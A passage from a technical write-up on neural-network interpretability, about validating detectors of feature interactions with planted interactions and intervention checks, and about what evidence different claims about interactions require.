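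Form and input dependence are harder to match. A network may learn an interaction planted by fine-tuning as a simple addition to what it already does, while an interaction from its original training may involve many components and appear only in certain contexts. Fine-tuning can also alter existing interactions, so the tester should check that the pairs reported in the original network have similar finite differences in the fine-tuned copy.

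### Whether intervention checks are circular

An intervention check replaces features and compares outputs, as perturbation detectors do, so it can repeat the detector's calculation. This happens when the detector computes a finite difference and the check uses the same baseline and context. The check then returns the same number, including any error from an unrealistic baseline.

The objection is weaker when the check uses values and contexts that the detector never used. The check on the king and queen sentences, for example, uses four real sentences and needs no baseline. If a row of zeros had distorted the detector's output, we would have no particular reason to expect it to predict the right result for those sentences, or for new combinations of features.

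For other kinds of detector, interventions are already independent evidence. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the effect of removing a single feature. Predictions from gradients had the same sign as the measured effect far more often than predictions from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations. This difference shows that the intervention check doesn't confirm every prediction it is given.

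Both the detector and the check describe how the network responds when someone changes its inputs or activations. The intervention measures exactly what is needed to test a claim about that response. But if the claim is about normal operation, all four combinations of the two features should be inputs or states that occur without intervention, which is often hard to guarantee for internal features.

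### The evidence that each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| This pair interacts at this input | All four combinations of realistic values on this network, for a stated context and output scale, with a prediction made in advance and control pairs near zero | A high rank from a detector that did well on other networks |
| These are all the interactions | A stated minimum strength, high recall on varied plants of similar strength in the same network, and accurate predictions for new combinations of features | A perfect score on 20 plants, or agreement between detectors |
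| The task has this interaction | Data that contain all four combinations, several kinds of accurate model that learn the interaction, worse predictions from models that can't use the pair jointly, and a reason to rule out a missing variable | One accurate network that contains it |
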